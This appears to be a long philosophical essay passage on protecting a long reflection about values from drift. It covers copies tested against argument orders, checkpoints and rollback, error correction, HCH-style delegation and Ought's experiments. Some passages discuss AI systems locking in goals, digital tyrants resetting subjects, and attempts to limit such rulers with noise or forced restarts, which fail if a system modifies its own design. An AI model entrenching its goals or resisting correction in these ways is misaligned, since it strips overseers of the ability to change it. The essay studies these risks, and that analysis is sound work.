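A shared bias is hard to find by comparing runs, but path dependence is easier to find because organisers can vary the path on purpose and see whether the result changes. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe a test of this kind in *AGI and Lock-in* (Forethought, 2023), a paper on whether an institution run by artificial minds could keep the same goals for millions of years. They imagine that the institution stores its goals as one or more minds, either emulated people or AI systems, and starts up a fresh copy whenever it faces an unclear case. The copy has had no time to drift, but it may have to learn a great deal about a changed world before it can judge the case, and its values could shift as it learns.

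For an important decision, the institution would run many copies of the same mind and give each a different summary, with the evidence and arguments in a different order. One copy might read the case for giving animals' suffering equal weight before the case for special duties to one's own family, while another reads them in reverse. If the first then favours animals and the second favours families, the order has influenced at least one of them. Finnveden and colleagues would treat this as a sign of drift if the copies themselves think the order should not matter. The copies could also compare their views and advise on what further copies should read. Finnveden and colleagues think this would make the result much less arbitrary, though perhaps not entirely free of arbitrariness.

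The institution could try only a sample of the possible orders, since ten arguments can be arranged in more than 3.6 million ways. If a fifth of the orders led to a different verdict, ten copies given random orders would have an 89 per cent chance of including at least one. If only one order in a hundred did, even a hundred copies would have a 37 per cent chance of missing them all. Missing these rare orders hardly matters if the order is random, but a manipulator could look for one and use it.

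The test also wouldn't detect an argument that misleads people no matter when they encounter it. For example, every copy that tasted the candy would want more, whatever it had read beforehand. Finnveden and colleagues also suggest having less informed copies check the reasoning of better informed ones, which might catch some of these cases.

If copies keep disagreeing, a sufficiently cautious institution could stop them from considering the troublesome argument and choose a safe option, even if it isn't the best one. It could even design weak AI systems to recognise the argument and keep it away from everyone else. At the extreme, it could halt philosophical progress altogether, and incoherent values would survive because nobody was allowed to examine them. That would suit an institution that only wanted to keep its goals, but it would end a long reflection. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge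 that their methods would suppress changes that come from learning as well as unwanted ones.

### Whether sound reflections would converge

In the Bayesian example, sound runs agreed 80 per cent of the time. If they agreed only 10 per cent of the time, agreement would still raise confidence from 50 to 91 per cent when errors are independent. But with the shared bias from the earlier example, agreement would lower confidence from 50 to 14 per cent, because unsound runs would agree more often than sound ones. So people need some idea of how likely good reflections are to converge before they can interpret agreement.

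Derek Parfit, who believed in objective moral truths, hoped that people reflecting separately would agree. He thought that they largely would if they knew the relevant facts, understood the arguments and were free from distorting influences. *Change My View?* (2026) summarises some mathematical results in the same spirit. Blackwell and Dubins proved in 1962 that two people who revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule will come to agree about future events if they see the same endless stream of evidence and neither began with a closed mind. In 1976 Aumann proved that if two such people start with the same beliefs, and each one's current probability for some event is common knowledge between them, those probabilities must be equal.

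These theorems are about beliefs, and two people who agree about every fact may still want different things. Sharon Street, a philosopher who thinks that what is valuable depends on the valuer's attitudes, has argued that agents could have coherent but bizarre or monstrous values. One such agent might care only about causing suffering. Another, adapted from Parfit, doesn't mind what happens to him on future Tuesdays, so he would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild headache on Wednesday. Carlsmith accepts that anyone who bases value on a person's idealised attitudes must allow for some agents like these. If they are possible, consistency and correct information don't guarantee agreement. Humans might still converge, but only because they started with similar values.

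It is also unclear whether a fully informed person would be a good guide for anyone else. In the 1990s, the philosophers Connie Rosati and David Sobel questioned accounts on which a person's good is what she would want if she had full information. One worry was that a single person might not be able to take in what many very different lives are like from the inside and still speak for the person she used to be. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with patterns of light bouncing between tiny mirrors. This being can explain the appeal only as a bit like happiness, and perhaps like abstract jazz. It insists that making a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. The ordinary Carlsmith can't tell whether it has seen something precious or has turned into an alien. Like Gloor, he worries that the result could depend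 on the order in which a person learns things.

Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that convergence is unlikely whether or not there are objective moral truths. If there are, future people are more likely to agree about them, but the truth may be so strange that most people would not want to act on it, or would avoid learning it. If there are none, it is hard to see why different people's reflections would reach the same conclusions. Even two people who became classical utilitarians, and so wanted as much happiness as possible, would have to agree on which experiences are best and what kinds of brain produce them most efficiently. They would also need to reflect in similar ways, for example by giving intuitions similar weight relative to simple theories.

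Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that the moral progress Ord describes does much to support the optimists. The change could be a single historical trend that might have gone another way, or a result of economic conditions that won't last. Some of it may come from pressure to conform. In 1890, after years of pressure from the American government to end polygamy, the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation against plural marriage, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. Counting their disapproval as independent support for monogamy would be the same mistake as overlooking a shared bias.

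The case against expecting complete agreement seems stronger than the case for it, but the checks may not require full agreement. Carlsmith doubts that many of his possible idealised selves would devote themselves to eating bricks or maximising helium in the universe. Nearly all of them could reject these projects while disagreeing about what to do instead. Separate reflections might likewise be much more reliable at ruling out some futures than at finding the best one.

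### What to do when runs disagree

The simplest response to disagreement is to continue reflecting. Whether this is likely to work depends on the cause of the disagreement. *A Bayesian Agent-Based Framework for Argument Exchange Across Networks* (2023) uses a computer model of deliberation to distinguish two causes. People who start with similar views and reason in similar ways can reach different conclusions because they have heard different arguments, in which case sharing the arguments should help. But people who have different ideas of how the world works can interpret the same evidence differently, and they may still disagree after sharing everything they know.

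Continued discussion can also produce agreement that means very little. In *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), groups of three language models debated questions, sometimes for twelve rounds. Agreement became more common over time, while changes of answer became rare. Often the third model adopted a view the other two had held at the start, and later rounds hardly revised it. Organisers should therefore record each run's conclusions before letting runs talk to each other, because later conclusions may not be independent.

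If the disagreement persists, the groups could bargain. In Moorhouse and MacAskill's example, Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob cares a lot about litter. Bob agrees to recycle if Annie stops littering, and both think the world is better for it. On a larger scale, people with fairly ordinary values might take the Milky Way and leave the other galaxies to total utilitarians, who want the greatest possible sum of well-being. Each side could get almost everything it wanted. The groups might also find a use of resources that suits them all, such as a society whose members are both very happy and very wise.

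Bargaining works less well between groups that care about the same thing in incompatible ways. Two groups that want to devote the universe to worshipping different gods have little to trade. Groups can also make threats. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she could threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless he gives her what she wants, which could leave him worse off than if they had never met. Moorhouse and MacAskill think even a few such threats, if carried out, could destroy much of the value of the future, and they are not sure a legal system could reliably prevent threats.

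Dividing resources without further deals requires less cooperation, but it satisfies groups with modest aims much better than groups that want as much of something as possible. Each group also needs to be free to use its share as it likes, because under majority rule the others could ban what it values most.

Finally, people could accept that reflection doesn't settle the question. They could rule out the options rejected in every run and choose among the rest, knowing that a different choice would have been just as defensible. Carlsmith thinks some of these choices create a person's values rather than discover them, and that people remain free to make them even when all their idealised selves agree. When a friend was distressed that his idealised self might resemble the Harry Potter villain Voldemort, Carlsmith replied that the friend could refuse to follow that self.

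## Saving earlier states and rolling back

It helps to be able to return to an earlier state when a reflection goes wrong, whether the reflection consists of one run or many. A checkpoint is a saved state of a mind, group or institution, and a rollback is a return to a checkpoint after someone judges that a later change was corruption.

Suppose an emulated woman called Nadia wants to spend a century working out what people owe to animals. She saves a copy of herself, then reads and argues for a year. A panel then puts the same questions to the new Nadia and the saved one, and compares their answers. If the panel thinks she has learned something, her new state becomes the latest checkpoint. If it thinks something has corrupted her, it restores the saved Nadia, who starts the year again. This process repeats for each year of the century. It is hard to decide who should sit on the panel, but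 one option is to give the job to her earlier self.

### What people can save

People could save the entire state of a digital mind. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Carl Shulman (2010) suggested regularly saving the states of emulations to identify the state in which each one is most productive. People could also use these saved states to protect values.

A saved mind holds far more than a written record. Finnveden and colleagues give the example of the Bible, whose writers still influence the world but did not record enough of their views for anyone to work out what they would have thought of moral problems created by new technology. People could ask a saved mind about such problems directly. If emulation never becomes possible, an artificial mind could partly substitute for a saved one. It could talk with a group of people at length about how their principles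 apply to unusual cases, and store extensive data about them to help predict what they would have said.

Human societies can save much less, though they can keep records and restore old laws. The United States banned alcohol by constitutional amendment in 1919 and repealed the ban in 1933, which was a kind of rollback. But most adults who lived under the ban could remember life without it. Three centuries into a long reflection, everyone who read the old laws would have been shaped by the changes they were trying to judge, and might misunderstand the laws or find them quaint.

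A society could also leave some communities out of the reflection, as a living record of how people used to think. These communities would be an imperfect checkpoint, because they would still change as new generations replaced old ones. Consulting them would change them too, since their members would have to study three centuries of philosophy to judge whether it had gone wrong. A community that did recognise corruption could not restore anybody else to an earlier state, and could only try to persuade them or take over from them.

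### Protecting a saved mind from hardware faults

A checkpoint is useful only if it stays intact. Suppose each binary digit of the saved Nadia has a 1 per cent chance of flipping between inspections, a far higher rate than in real hardware. If the computer keeps three copies of each digit and uses the majority value, the chance that a given digit is wrong falls to about 1 in 3,400. With five copies it is about 1 in 100,000, and with seven about 1 in 3 million. At each inspection the computer also corrects any copy that disagrees with the majority, so that faults don't build up.

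This is the simplest form of digital error correction. More efficient codes need less space. Under certain assumptions, the noisy-channel theorem implies that a fixed multiple of the original storage is enough to make the chance of error as small as anyone likes, provided the message is long enough.

Running a mind is harder than storing it, because each operation uses the results of earlier ones and a single fault could spread. The remedy is to break the computation into parts, run each part several times on different hardware, and pass on only the most common result. If the original computation has *w* operations, keeping the overall risk of failure constant means the risk at each operation has to shrink in proportion to 1/*w*. Each extra repetition divides that risk by a roughly fixed factor, so the number of repetitions only has to grow in proportion to log *w*. The total work is then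 proportional to *w* log *w* instead of *w*. Finnveden and colleagues take this result from John von Neumann and Nicholas Pippenger.

Even very long computations need few repetitions of each operation. Suppose each repetition cuts the risk tenfold, and Nadia wants at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of any failure. A computation of a million operations then needs about 9 repetitions of each, and one of a trillion operations needs about 15, so a computation a million times longer needs less than twice as many repetitions per operation.

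These methods assume that faults are independent, but a meteor that hit the computer would destroy all seven copies at once. Such events are rare and easy to notice, so the institution could store copies in many distant places and replace any it lost. Finnveden and colleagues conclude that only a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate action could then destroy all the copies.

### Why perfect storage does not stop drift

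Digital error correction ensures that a computer stores data faithfully and runs programs correctly, but it does nothing about changes that come from running those programs correctly on new information. Suppose Nadia reads a brilliant, dishonest book and becomes a fanatic. If seven computers are running her in step, the same change will occur on all seven, and a majority vote among them will detect no fault.

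Perhaps designers could keep some artificial minds' values in a separate file that learning never changes. But human values seem to be spread across many habits, intuitions and ways of thinking, which are the same things that change when a person learns. Even a separate file might not keep a mind's values fixed, since most goals depend on concepts whose meaning can shift. An institution might preserve the rule "treat all persons equally" word for word for a million years, but the rule would require very different things depending on whether the institution came to count a million copies of one emulation as a million persons or as one.

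A majority vote among copies can correct a flipped digit because the original digit is the right one. Values have no equivalent, because a value that differs from the saved state may be the result of moral learning rather than an error.

### How the risks add up

If each period of reflection carries a 1 per cent risk of corruption, the chance of at least one corruption over 100 periods is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent. If a checker compares each new state with the last checkpoint and catches 90 per cent of corruptions, the risk of an uncaught corruption falls to 0.1 per cent per period, or about 9.5 per cent over 100 periods.

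This is a large improvement, but it only delays the rise in risk, which is back to 63 per cent after 1,000 periods. To keep the risk below 10 per cent for 10,000 periods, the checker would have to catch 99.9 per cent of corruptions.

The checker will also reject some real insights. If it rejects each one with probability 20 per cent, the chance that it accepts ten in a row is 0.8^10, or about 11 per cent. This matters most when each insight builds on the one before. For instance, someone who never accepts that animals feel pain will not go on to ask how to weigh that pain against human interests.

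A stricter checker would catch more corruption but reject more insights. The table uses invented figures to illustrate how quickly both effects compound.

| Checker | Corruptions caught | Insights rejected | Risk of corruption over 100 periods | Chance that ten insights all survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 63% | 100% |
| Lenient | 50% | 5% | 39% | 60% |
| Moderate | 90% | 20% | 9.5% | 11% |
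| Strict | 99% | 50% | 1% | 0.1% |

Most rollbacks might be mistakes. Suppose 1,000 periods contain 100 real insights and 10 corruptions. The moderate checker would reject 20 of the insights and 9 of the corruptions, so about two-thirds of its rollbacks would discard a real insight.

One remedy is to review each rejected change a second time. If the checker's mistakes are random, this reduces the chance of losing an insight from 20 to 4 per cent, and all ten insights survive about 66 per cent of the time. But rejected corruptions are also reviewed again. If the checker has to catch each one twice, it catches only 81 per cent of them, and the risk over 100 periods rises from 9.5 to about 17 per cent. A second review also won't help an idea that the checker is consistently biased against.

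### Resetting minds but keeping their work

A full rollback discards everything that happened since the checkpoint. If Nadia proved theorems during the year she became a fanatic, she loses the theorems too. A partial rollback resets the minds but keeps selected results. For example, a community of emulations could return to its state of fifty years earlier and keep its discoveries in physics and medicine.

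Some record has to survive in any case. If the panel restores Nadia and gives her the same books in the same order, she will probably become a fanatic again, and in a perfectly repeatable simulation she certainly will. So the panel has to change something, for example by removing the book that misled her or warning her about it. But a warning also influences her. After enough rollbacks, she might end up with a long list of forbidden topics and no way to find out whether the panel was right about any of them.

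The results people keep after a rollback can also bring the corruption back. If a bad argument misled Nadia and her notes contain it, the restored Nadia may read them and make the same mistake. Leaving out the argument may not be enough, because a fanatic who writes a history of moral philosophy will choose evidence that favours her side. A proof is safer to keep than a history, since the restored Nadia can check each step without trusting whoever wrote it. Moral conclusions, which the reflection is meant to produce, are the hardest to check this way.

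A very short report would pass on less of a dangerous argument's influence. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, describe a digital inspector that examines a private computer, reports whether anything criminal is happening, and then discards its memory of the visit. A copy of Nadia could likewise study a dangerous argument, report only whether it was sound, and return to her earlier state. A one-word verdict could hardly make anyone a fanatic by itself, but it could be wrong. If an unsound argument had convinced the copy, she would report that it was sound.

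### Slow drift and damaged checkers

Comparing each state with the one before can miss a gradual change. Suppose Nadia's concern for honesty weakens by 1 per cent a year, and the panel notices only changes of 5 per cent or more. It will approve her every year, and after a century she will have about 37 per cent of her original concern left.

The panel could also compare her with older checkpoints, such as those saved ten and a hundred years earlier. The ten-year comparison would show a drop of nearly 10 per cent, enough to notice. But moral learning accumulates too, so a large difference after a century doesn't show that anything went wrong.

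Once the panel has found a problem, it has to decide how far back to go. If one event caused the damage and its effects remained visible, the panel could locate it by testing the middle checkpoint, then the middle of whichever half contained the change, and so on. With 1,000 checkpoints, this would take only about ten tests. Slow drift has no single starting point. Each checkpoint is a little worse than the last in one respect and perhaps better in others, so going back further removes more of the damage but also loses more of what was learned.

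The checkers can also go wrong, because they have to hear a new argument to judge it, and it may persuade them for the same bad reasons. Suppose the checker in the earlier example is as vulnerable as the people it checks, with a 1 per cent chance per period of failing unnoticed and catching nothing from then on. The risk of corruption over 100 periods would then be about 32 per cent instead of 9.5 per cent. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that if even a few checkers remain unaffected and suspect a problem, they could raise the alarm and have everyone reset, including the other checkers. This would fail if the argument persuaded every checker.

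Letting the changed mind decide whether to roll back would be even worse. Bostrom and Shulman warn that people may alter their motives without foreseeing the drawbacks, and that the new motives may make them unwilling to change back. Someone else must therefore hold the power to restore a checkpoint, and they could misuse it.

### What a rollback cannot undo

Restoring an earlier state of a mind doesn't undo what that mind has done since. If Nadia persuaded her government to exterminate a species during her year as a fanatic, a rollback will not bring the species back. It also won't recall a spaceship or make people forget how to build a weapon. If she sent copies of herself elsewhere or won followers, they will carry on without her.

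A restarted digital mind could also have goals and values that are out of line with the state of the world, according to Formation Research, a group that studies lock-in. A leader restored from a fifty-year-old checkpoint would not know her current colleagues or the treaties she had signed since. She could read about them, but catching up would expose her to much of what had changed her the first time.

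Rollback is therefore most useful before anyone acts on the conclusions. If Nadia spends the year in a sealed library, almost all of its effects are in her mind and her notes, and the panel can reverse them. A long reflection is already meant to put off irreversible choices, and Bostrom and Shulman are especially wary of changes that could remove the will to reverse them. But a reflection that relied on rollback would have to delay some urgent and useful actions as well as harmful ones.

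### Whether it is acceptable to reset a mind

Resetting someone by an hour might be no worse for her than forgetting an evening, but resetting her by fifty years would erase friendships, projects and perhaps most of what made her who she was. That starts to look like killing one person and reviving another. Rolling back a whole community would also leave out anyone born since the checkpoint. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that frequent resets would raise severe ethical problems for human minds, and that artificial minds might matter morally too. They add that it may be possible to design artificial minds that resets would not harm.

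Rolling a person back to an earlier state would be easier to justify if she consented. In a footnote to *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, which describes a future in which people exist as software, Holden Karnofsky imagines New Yorkers who make copies of themselves to try living in Chicago. He suggests that any copy who regretted the move could choose to replace herself with another copy of the version that stayed in New York. He grants that this raises questions about personal identity, but the person who loses her memories of Chicago at least makes the decision herself.

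Rollback after corruption usually lacks this feature. Nadia agreed to the scheme before she became a fanatic, and as a fanatic she may beg the panel to spare her. Her earlier consent resembles a promise. People often hold each other to promises they no longer want to keep, but few would accept that a promise made fifty years ago could authorise somebody's death. Bostrom and Shulman also argue that informed consent doesn't reliably protect digital minds, partly because someone could engineer a mind to give it.

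However, the panel could restore the saved Nadia to her role in the reflection without deleting the changed one, who could retire instead. Karnofsky describes digital people who finish a temporary task and then live pleasantly at a very slow speed, which takes little computing power. Bostrom and Shulman similarly suggest that when early AI systems are restricted for public safety, people could preserve copies of the systems' states and compensate them later, when it is safe.

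Keeping the changed Nadia would also make the panel's mistakes easier to correct. If it wrongly rejected an insight, a wiser panel could hear her out a century later. But a society that kept everyone it rejected would accumulate many possible fanatics, some of them very persuasive, and would have to guard them without mistreating them.

### Using rollback to prevent change for good

The same technology could keep a tyranny in place. In Karnofsky's example, the head of a digital community takes control of the software that runs its virtual environment. He reprograms it to reset the environment and everyone in it whenever certain things are about to change, such as who is in power or which religion is dominant. Someone outside could still destroy or alter the server, but if the community had settled far out in space, there might be nobody within light-years who wanted to.

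Karnofsky finds this disturbing, though he thinks similar resets could also protect basic human rights or stop any dictator from gaining power. Bostrom and Shulman likewise expect that exact copies of minds could make institutions extremely stable, whether the copies were committed to protecting minority rights, upholding a tyranny or renouncing war.

Past tyrannies had no such protection against change. Formation Research points to North Korea, where successive leaders have differed in personality, health and competence despite the regime's efforts to stay the same. A digital ruler would not need a successor. The group therefore suggests weakening such a ruler's error correction, for example by adding random noise to an AI system's internal settings. Another option is to build in regular restarts, which would interrupt the ruler's control and give others a chance to act. The group concedes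 that noise would probably make the system worse at everything else, and that restarts would fail if the system could modify its own design. Restarts could also help a tyrant, since a ruler who always returned to the same saved state would never develop doubts.

Competition might limit this kind of lock-in, because a community that kept erasing what it learned would fall behind its rivals. But partial resets would reduce that disadvantage, since a tyrant could reset his subjects' loyalties while keeping their research.

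Nadia's panel and Karnofsky's dictator differ mainly in how they treat the checkpoint. The panel examines each change and moves the checkpoint forward whenever it approves one, so Nadia's values can end up far from where they began. The dictator keeps one checkpoint forever and rejects certain changes without asking whether there were good reasons for them. But a panel could drift into the dictator's approach just by becoming more cautious. The strict checker in the table lets ten successive insights through only once in a thousand attempts, and people living under it might find it hard to tell their reflection from a lock-in.

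## Keeping each episode of deliberation short

A panel can roll Nadia back only if it notices that something has corrupted her. Another safeguard is to give her little time to become corrupted. Each morning the organisers start a fresh copy of the saved Nadia. She reads the question and the notes left by earlier copies, works until evening, and adds a page of her own before her episode ends. After a year, 365 copies have worked on the question, and none is more than a day older than the Nadia who agreed to the scheme.

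Every copy stops at the end of the day whatever has happened to her, so nobody has to tell corruption from moral learning. But anything she learned is also lost unless she managed to write it down.

Ordinary people could only approximate the scheme. They could serve short terms, but each replacement would already have been shaped by the society around her.

### Fresh copies of one saved mind

Carl Shulman described the basic mechanism in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, although he was writing about labour, policing and treaties rather than moral reflection. A government might examine an emulation's loyalties through psychological tests, staged situations and direct observation of its software, then save it and make billions of copies to staff an army, a civil service and a police force. Each copy would work briefly, and a fresh copy of the saved state would replace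 it before its experiences could change its values.

Some jobs take longer to learn than one short episode allows. For these, Shulman suggested letting a copy learn what it needs, taking a new snapshot, and using copies of that snapshot for the remaining subtasks. For example, Nadia could spend a month studying animal minds, and then thousands of copies of her could work for an hour each. But the month might change her values, and every later copy would inherit the change. If the organisers added another month of study to the latest snapshot 1,200 times, the final Nadia would have studied for a century, and her values could have drifted throughout that time.

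The copies also have to accept deletion. Shulman thinks some people would, and cites a survey about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. More than a third of the philosophers surveyed accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought she dies. Others might accept deletion for a cause, as soldiers accept the risk of death. This is a problem for moral reflection because minds chosen for their willingness to be deleted may have unusual views about death, one of the subjects they would have to consider.

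Robin Hanson's reply, *Shulman On Superorgs*, mainly disputes Shulman's larger prediction that emulations would form a few enormous organisations with shared values, but one of its objections also applies to reflection. Hanson expects that relying on brief copies of a single mind could greatly reduce innovation. Copies that do different work adapt to it in different ways, and there may be no easy way to merge these adaptations into one mind. The copy that is best on average may be much worse at each task than a specialist. Hanson also thinks that pushing human minds further towards perfect loyalty would probably weaken something else, such as mental agility. These losses might be tolerable in a police force, since much of its work is the same from day to day, but they matter more in a reflection, which is supposed to discover things.

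### Humans consulting HCH

Paul Christiano's scheme gets more out of short episodes by letting copies of a person delegate to further copies. He calls it HCH, a recursive acronym for "humans consulting HCH". He imagines a man called Hugh with a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would answer it if he had the machine. When Hugh consults it, he in effect consults a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. Christiano proposed HCH in 2016 as a target for AI systems that learn by imitating people. He thought it was the best available precise definition of a person's enlightened judgement, though he said it had plenty of problems.

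A practical version needs limits on time and on the number of levels. Suppose Nadia has an hour and may ask copies of herself five subquestions. Her question is whether the player in Dai's example may shut down the computer game in which seemingly sentient creatures have evolved. She asks one copy how likely it is that such creatures feel anything, and another whether their lives are mostly good. A third considers whether a painless death harms a creature. A fourth works out what else the computer could do, and a fifth looks for alternatives to running the game or deleting it.

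The copy who received the question about painless death also has an hour, and doesn't need to know about the game. She asks five more copies whether death can be bad for someone who never expects it, whether it is worse for a creature with plans, whether a replacement makes up for the loss, how death differs from dreamless sleep, and which common beliefs about death come only from fear of pain. They answer without help. She combines their answers and replies briefly that a painless death usually harms a creature by taking away good experiences, and harms it more if it has plans.

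The first Nadia reads this alongside the other four replies, which suggest that the creatures may well feel something, that their lives seem good, that the computer could do useful work elsewhere, and that the player could save the game and pause it. She concludes that the player should save the game rather than delete it. Her conclusion depends partly on a view about death that she considered for only a few minutes.

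With two levels below the first Nadia, 31 episodes contribute to the answer. With four levels, the total is

1 + 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 = 781

The 781 copies together do nearly 20 weeks of full-time work, though each thinks for only an hour. If every copy above the bottom level asks *b* subquestions, and there are *d* levels below the first, the total number of episodes is (*b*^(*d*+1) − 1)/(*b* − 1). Most of the work happens at the bottom level, where 625 of the copies have nobody to consult.

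*Factored Cognition*, a project page from the research organisation Ought, describes a similar thought experiment in which a person has 15 minutes and 100 very fast assistants just like herself. If each assistant has 100 more, about 2,500 hours of work go into the answer. Ought calls this division of thought into many small, mostly independent tasks "factored cognition".

It is unclear how hard a problem such a tree could solve. Christiano guessed that ten levels of people, where each person has one day and can ask ten subquestions, might be roughly enough to get from knowing no calculus to general relativity. That would take over a billion days of work, or about 3 million years. He admitted that most people are less optimistic. His questioner pointed out that one day isn't enough even to become fluent in calculus.

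### How drift returns through the notes

Even if every copy starts out the same, the notes can change, as a simple error showed in a 2018 experiment by Ought. In the experiment, 103 volunteer programmers worked on mathematical puzzles in relay, taking ten-minute turns and passing their code and notes to someone new. They started 40 problems and solved four, although many of the problems had only a few turns. The longest chain, of 41 people, made substantial progress, but one line of code contained a mistake that was still there when the last person finished. The problem was so large that nobody had much chance of finding the mistake in ten minutes.

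A moral mistake could survive in the same way. If the fortieth Nadia writes that promises to the dead don't count, the next copy can check the claim or build on it. If every copy checks everything, the reflection can't get further than one copy can verify in a day. Delegating the checks helps, but then she has to trust the reports. If she trusts the notes instead, the conclusions can drift a long way even though her own values stay the same.

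In a simple model, each episode shifts the conclusions by one unit, and the notes carry some fraction of the accumulated shift into the next episode. The total shift depends heavily on that fraction. The table gives the total after 10,000 episodes, first for shifts in random directions and then for shifts that all go in the same direction.

| Share of the shift passed on | Typical total, random directions | Total, same direction |
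|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 1.2 | 2 |
| 90% | 2.3 | 10 |
| 99% | 7.1 | 100 |
| 100% | 100 | 10,000 |

If the notes pass on 90 per cent of what each copy has picked up, random errors mostly fade, but both a lesson that every copy learns again and a bias that affects every copy build up tenfold.

Some ideas might also spread because of their effect on readers. A commenter on Christiano's scheme imagined a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into giving the same answer. Christiano also notes that a large group puts selection pressure on whatever passes through it. If copies tend to repeat vivid or alarming notes and drop dull ones, the notes that remain after thousands of handovers may be the most repeatable rather than the most accurate.

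A group can even act on values that none of its members holds. In Christiano's example, someone asks what a person wants, receives a description of her values, and then asks which action is best according to that description. Both questions seem innocent, but if the description of Nadia's values includes her concern for suffering and omits her love of wild places, the second answer might be to pave over the forests because wild animals suffer there. Nadia would have rejected this plan, even though each copy did what she was asked. Christiano thinks good sense alone would not prevent this, and the people involved would need to understand which combinations of questions are dangerous.

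### Limiting the size of messages

One remedy is to make every note very short, like the one-word verdict that a copy of Nadia might give on a dangerous argument. Shulman suggested short messages for inspectors enforcing a treaty between two countries that distrust each other. The inspectors would be joint teams of emulations that search both countries for violations, and the organisers would regularly reset them to saved states. Their messages would be public and too short to hide a code, so the inspectors could report a violation without leaking military secrets.

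Christiano considered a stronger version in which no copy sees the whole of a long question or argument. If only fairly complex arguments can mislead a careful person, and each copy sees only simpler pieces, then no copy should encounter an argument that can mislead her. A copy evaluating a long case for a new morality would see one inference, or a summary of one, and other copies would handle the rest.

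If messages are very short, organisers could also test them all on a copy in advance. A vocabulary of 1,000 words allows a million two-word messages, but 10^30 ten-word messages, which is far too many to try. Christiano felt fairly safe assuming that none of 100 million questions would turn a careful person against the task, but fairly unsafe assuming the same of 10^30. For messages longer than two or three words, organisers would be relying on harmful ones being rare or hard to find.

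Splitting everything up also destroys some abilities. Wei Dai's example was translation. A person can translate a French sentence without being able to explain how, so the translation gets worse if no translator ever sees a whole sentence. If the pieces are small enough, the group may be able to do little more than consult a dictionary. Christiano was willing to give up such abilities if the remaining ones could still support increasingly sophisticated reasoning. He later added that his particular procedure could not work on its own, though he still found the general approach plausible.

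### Testing whether people can judge an argument in pieces

Ought (2020) tested how well people can evaluate an argument when each of them sees only part of it. In each trial, an expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and made a claim about it that was at least 90 per cent likely to be true, or at least 90 per cent likely to be false. The expert then used subclaims and short quotes to argue for the claim, whether or not it was true. A second expert chose quotes to rebut each step. Each judge saw only one step and estimated how likely it was to hold. The claim passed only if every step passed.

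The analysis covered 49 claims, 24 of them true, and 2,722 judgements. Judges who saw a claim without any argument did no better than chance. With subclaims and quotes, the procedure accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and only 1 of the 25 false ones, so it was right 69 per cent of the time. Rejecting every claim would have been right 51 per cent of the time.

Even this modest success is uncertain. The judges disagreed widely, and Ought chose the pass mark and the method of combining the judges' estimates after seeing the data. Two other choices gave accuracies of 59 and 55 per cent. A simpler version with quotes but no subclaims scored 65 per cent, too close to the full version's score to show whether adding subclaims helped. Ought's staff also wrote both the claims and the arguments.

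The mistakes show what short messages leave out. One false claim, that a film was about high-school activists, was supported by quotes calling the characters "kids" and "brats". The reviewer meant immature people in their twenties. Anyone who read the whole review could tell, since one character was a college graduate and there were other clues, but these were scattered through the review and a rebuttal could quote only 200 characters of text. Other reviewers showed that they liked a film by describing its scenes for a paragraph or two, without any one sentence that a judge could recognize as praise on its own.

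Film reviews are an easy case because someone can read the whole text and say which claims are true, whereas no expert can do that for a long reflection. Ought expected larger trees and rebuttals in the form of arguments to improve the results, but had not yet tried them.

The research group EleutherAI also tested dividing tasks into steps with GPT-3, an early language model far weaker than current ones. On arithmetic problems with one level of nesting, GPT-3 got 66 per cent right when it worked in steps and 15 per cent when it answered directly. With three levels, it got 17 and 2 per cent. Working in steps helped at every depth, but accuracy fell as the problems got deeper, since one wrong step can make the final answer wrong.

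The same would be true of Nadia's tree if the answer depended on every episode. If each of the 781 copies were 99.9 per cent reliable, the chance that all were right would be only 46 per cent. At 99 per cent reliability, it would be about 1 in 2,500. Errors may matter less in moral questions than in sums, because a copy can ignore a wrong reply, but only if she can tell that it is wrong.

### Whether moral insight can be divided

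Some moral work is easy to divide among copies. One copy could spend an hour looking for cases in which a principle about promises gives the wrong result, and another could check whether two principles conflict. A defender of HCH can also point out that someone who thinks for a hundred years divides her problem into smaller questions and considers them one at a time. But as she moves from one question to the next, she builds up memories, skills and feelings that she never puts into words, while a fresh copy has only the notes.

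Short episodes can include experiences as well as arguments. A copy could undergo something as brief as Hitchens's waterboarding within her hour and report the result. Years of looking after a dying parent, or decades of living under other people's contempt, would not fit. As with Gloor's copies, a written report would also lose some of what the experience taught.

Long experience can also change a person's character. Someone might lose a prejudice by working for years beside the people she looked down on. A fresh copy of her would start every hour with the prejudice intact, and might not believe a note saying she was wrong. A commenter on Christiano's work raised the related worry that a system built to imitate what people do over short periods discards internal changes that may greatly affect where they end up, so its good behaviour in short tests may be poor evidence of where it will lead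 in the long run.

These problems are less serious if the copies only check conclusions. A mind that has reflected for decades could propose that a common practice is wrong, and thousands of fresh copies could look for mistakes in its reasoning. The copies would be good at finding contradictions and factual errors, but much less able to judge a conclusion that rests on something the older mind learned to notice, and they might reject it for that reason.

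Organisers could instead save snapshots of several people after long and varied lives, such as a nurse, a refugee and a farmer, and run short episodes from each snapshot. Any drift from those lives would remain, but the organisers could examine each person at length before making copies, and the copies would have little time to drift further. The organisers would still have to decide whether a particular life, such as one that included a decade in a monastery, had prepared the person or corrupted them.

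## Giving earlier selves or unreflecting humans a veto

If organisers can't tell whether a decade in a monastery prepared someone or corrupted her, they could ask the person she was before she went. Under an endorsement test, a conclusion counts only if an earlier or less changed self accepts it. Suppose Nadia reflects for a century and concludes that humanity should redesign every wild habitat so that no animal eats another. Nobody would act on this until Nadia as she was before that century, restored from a checkpoint, had agreed.

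The judge could also be a less informed copy of Nadia, who might know the century's history and science but none of its moral arguments. Or it could be a living human who took no part in the reflection. That person would understand the present world better than the restored Nadia does, but would have less claim to speak for the values she started with.

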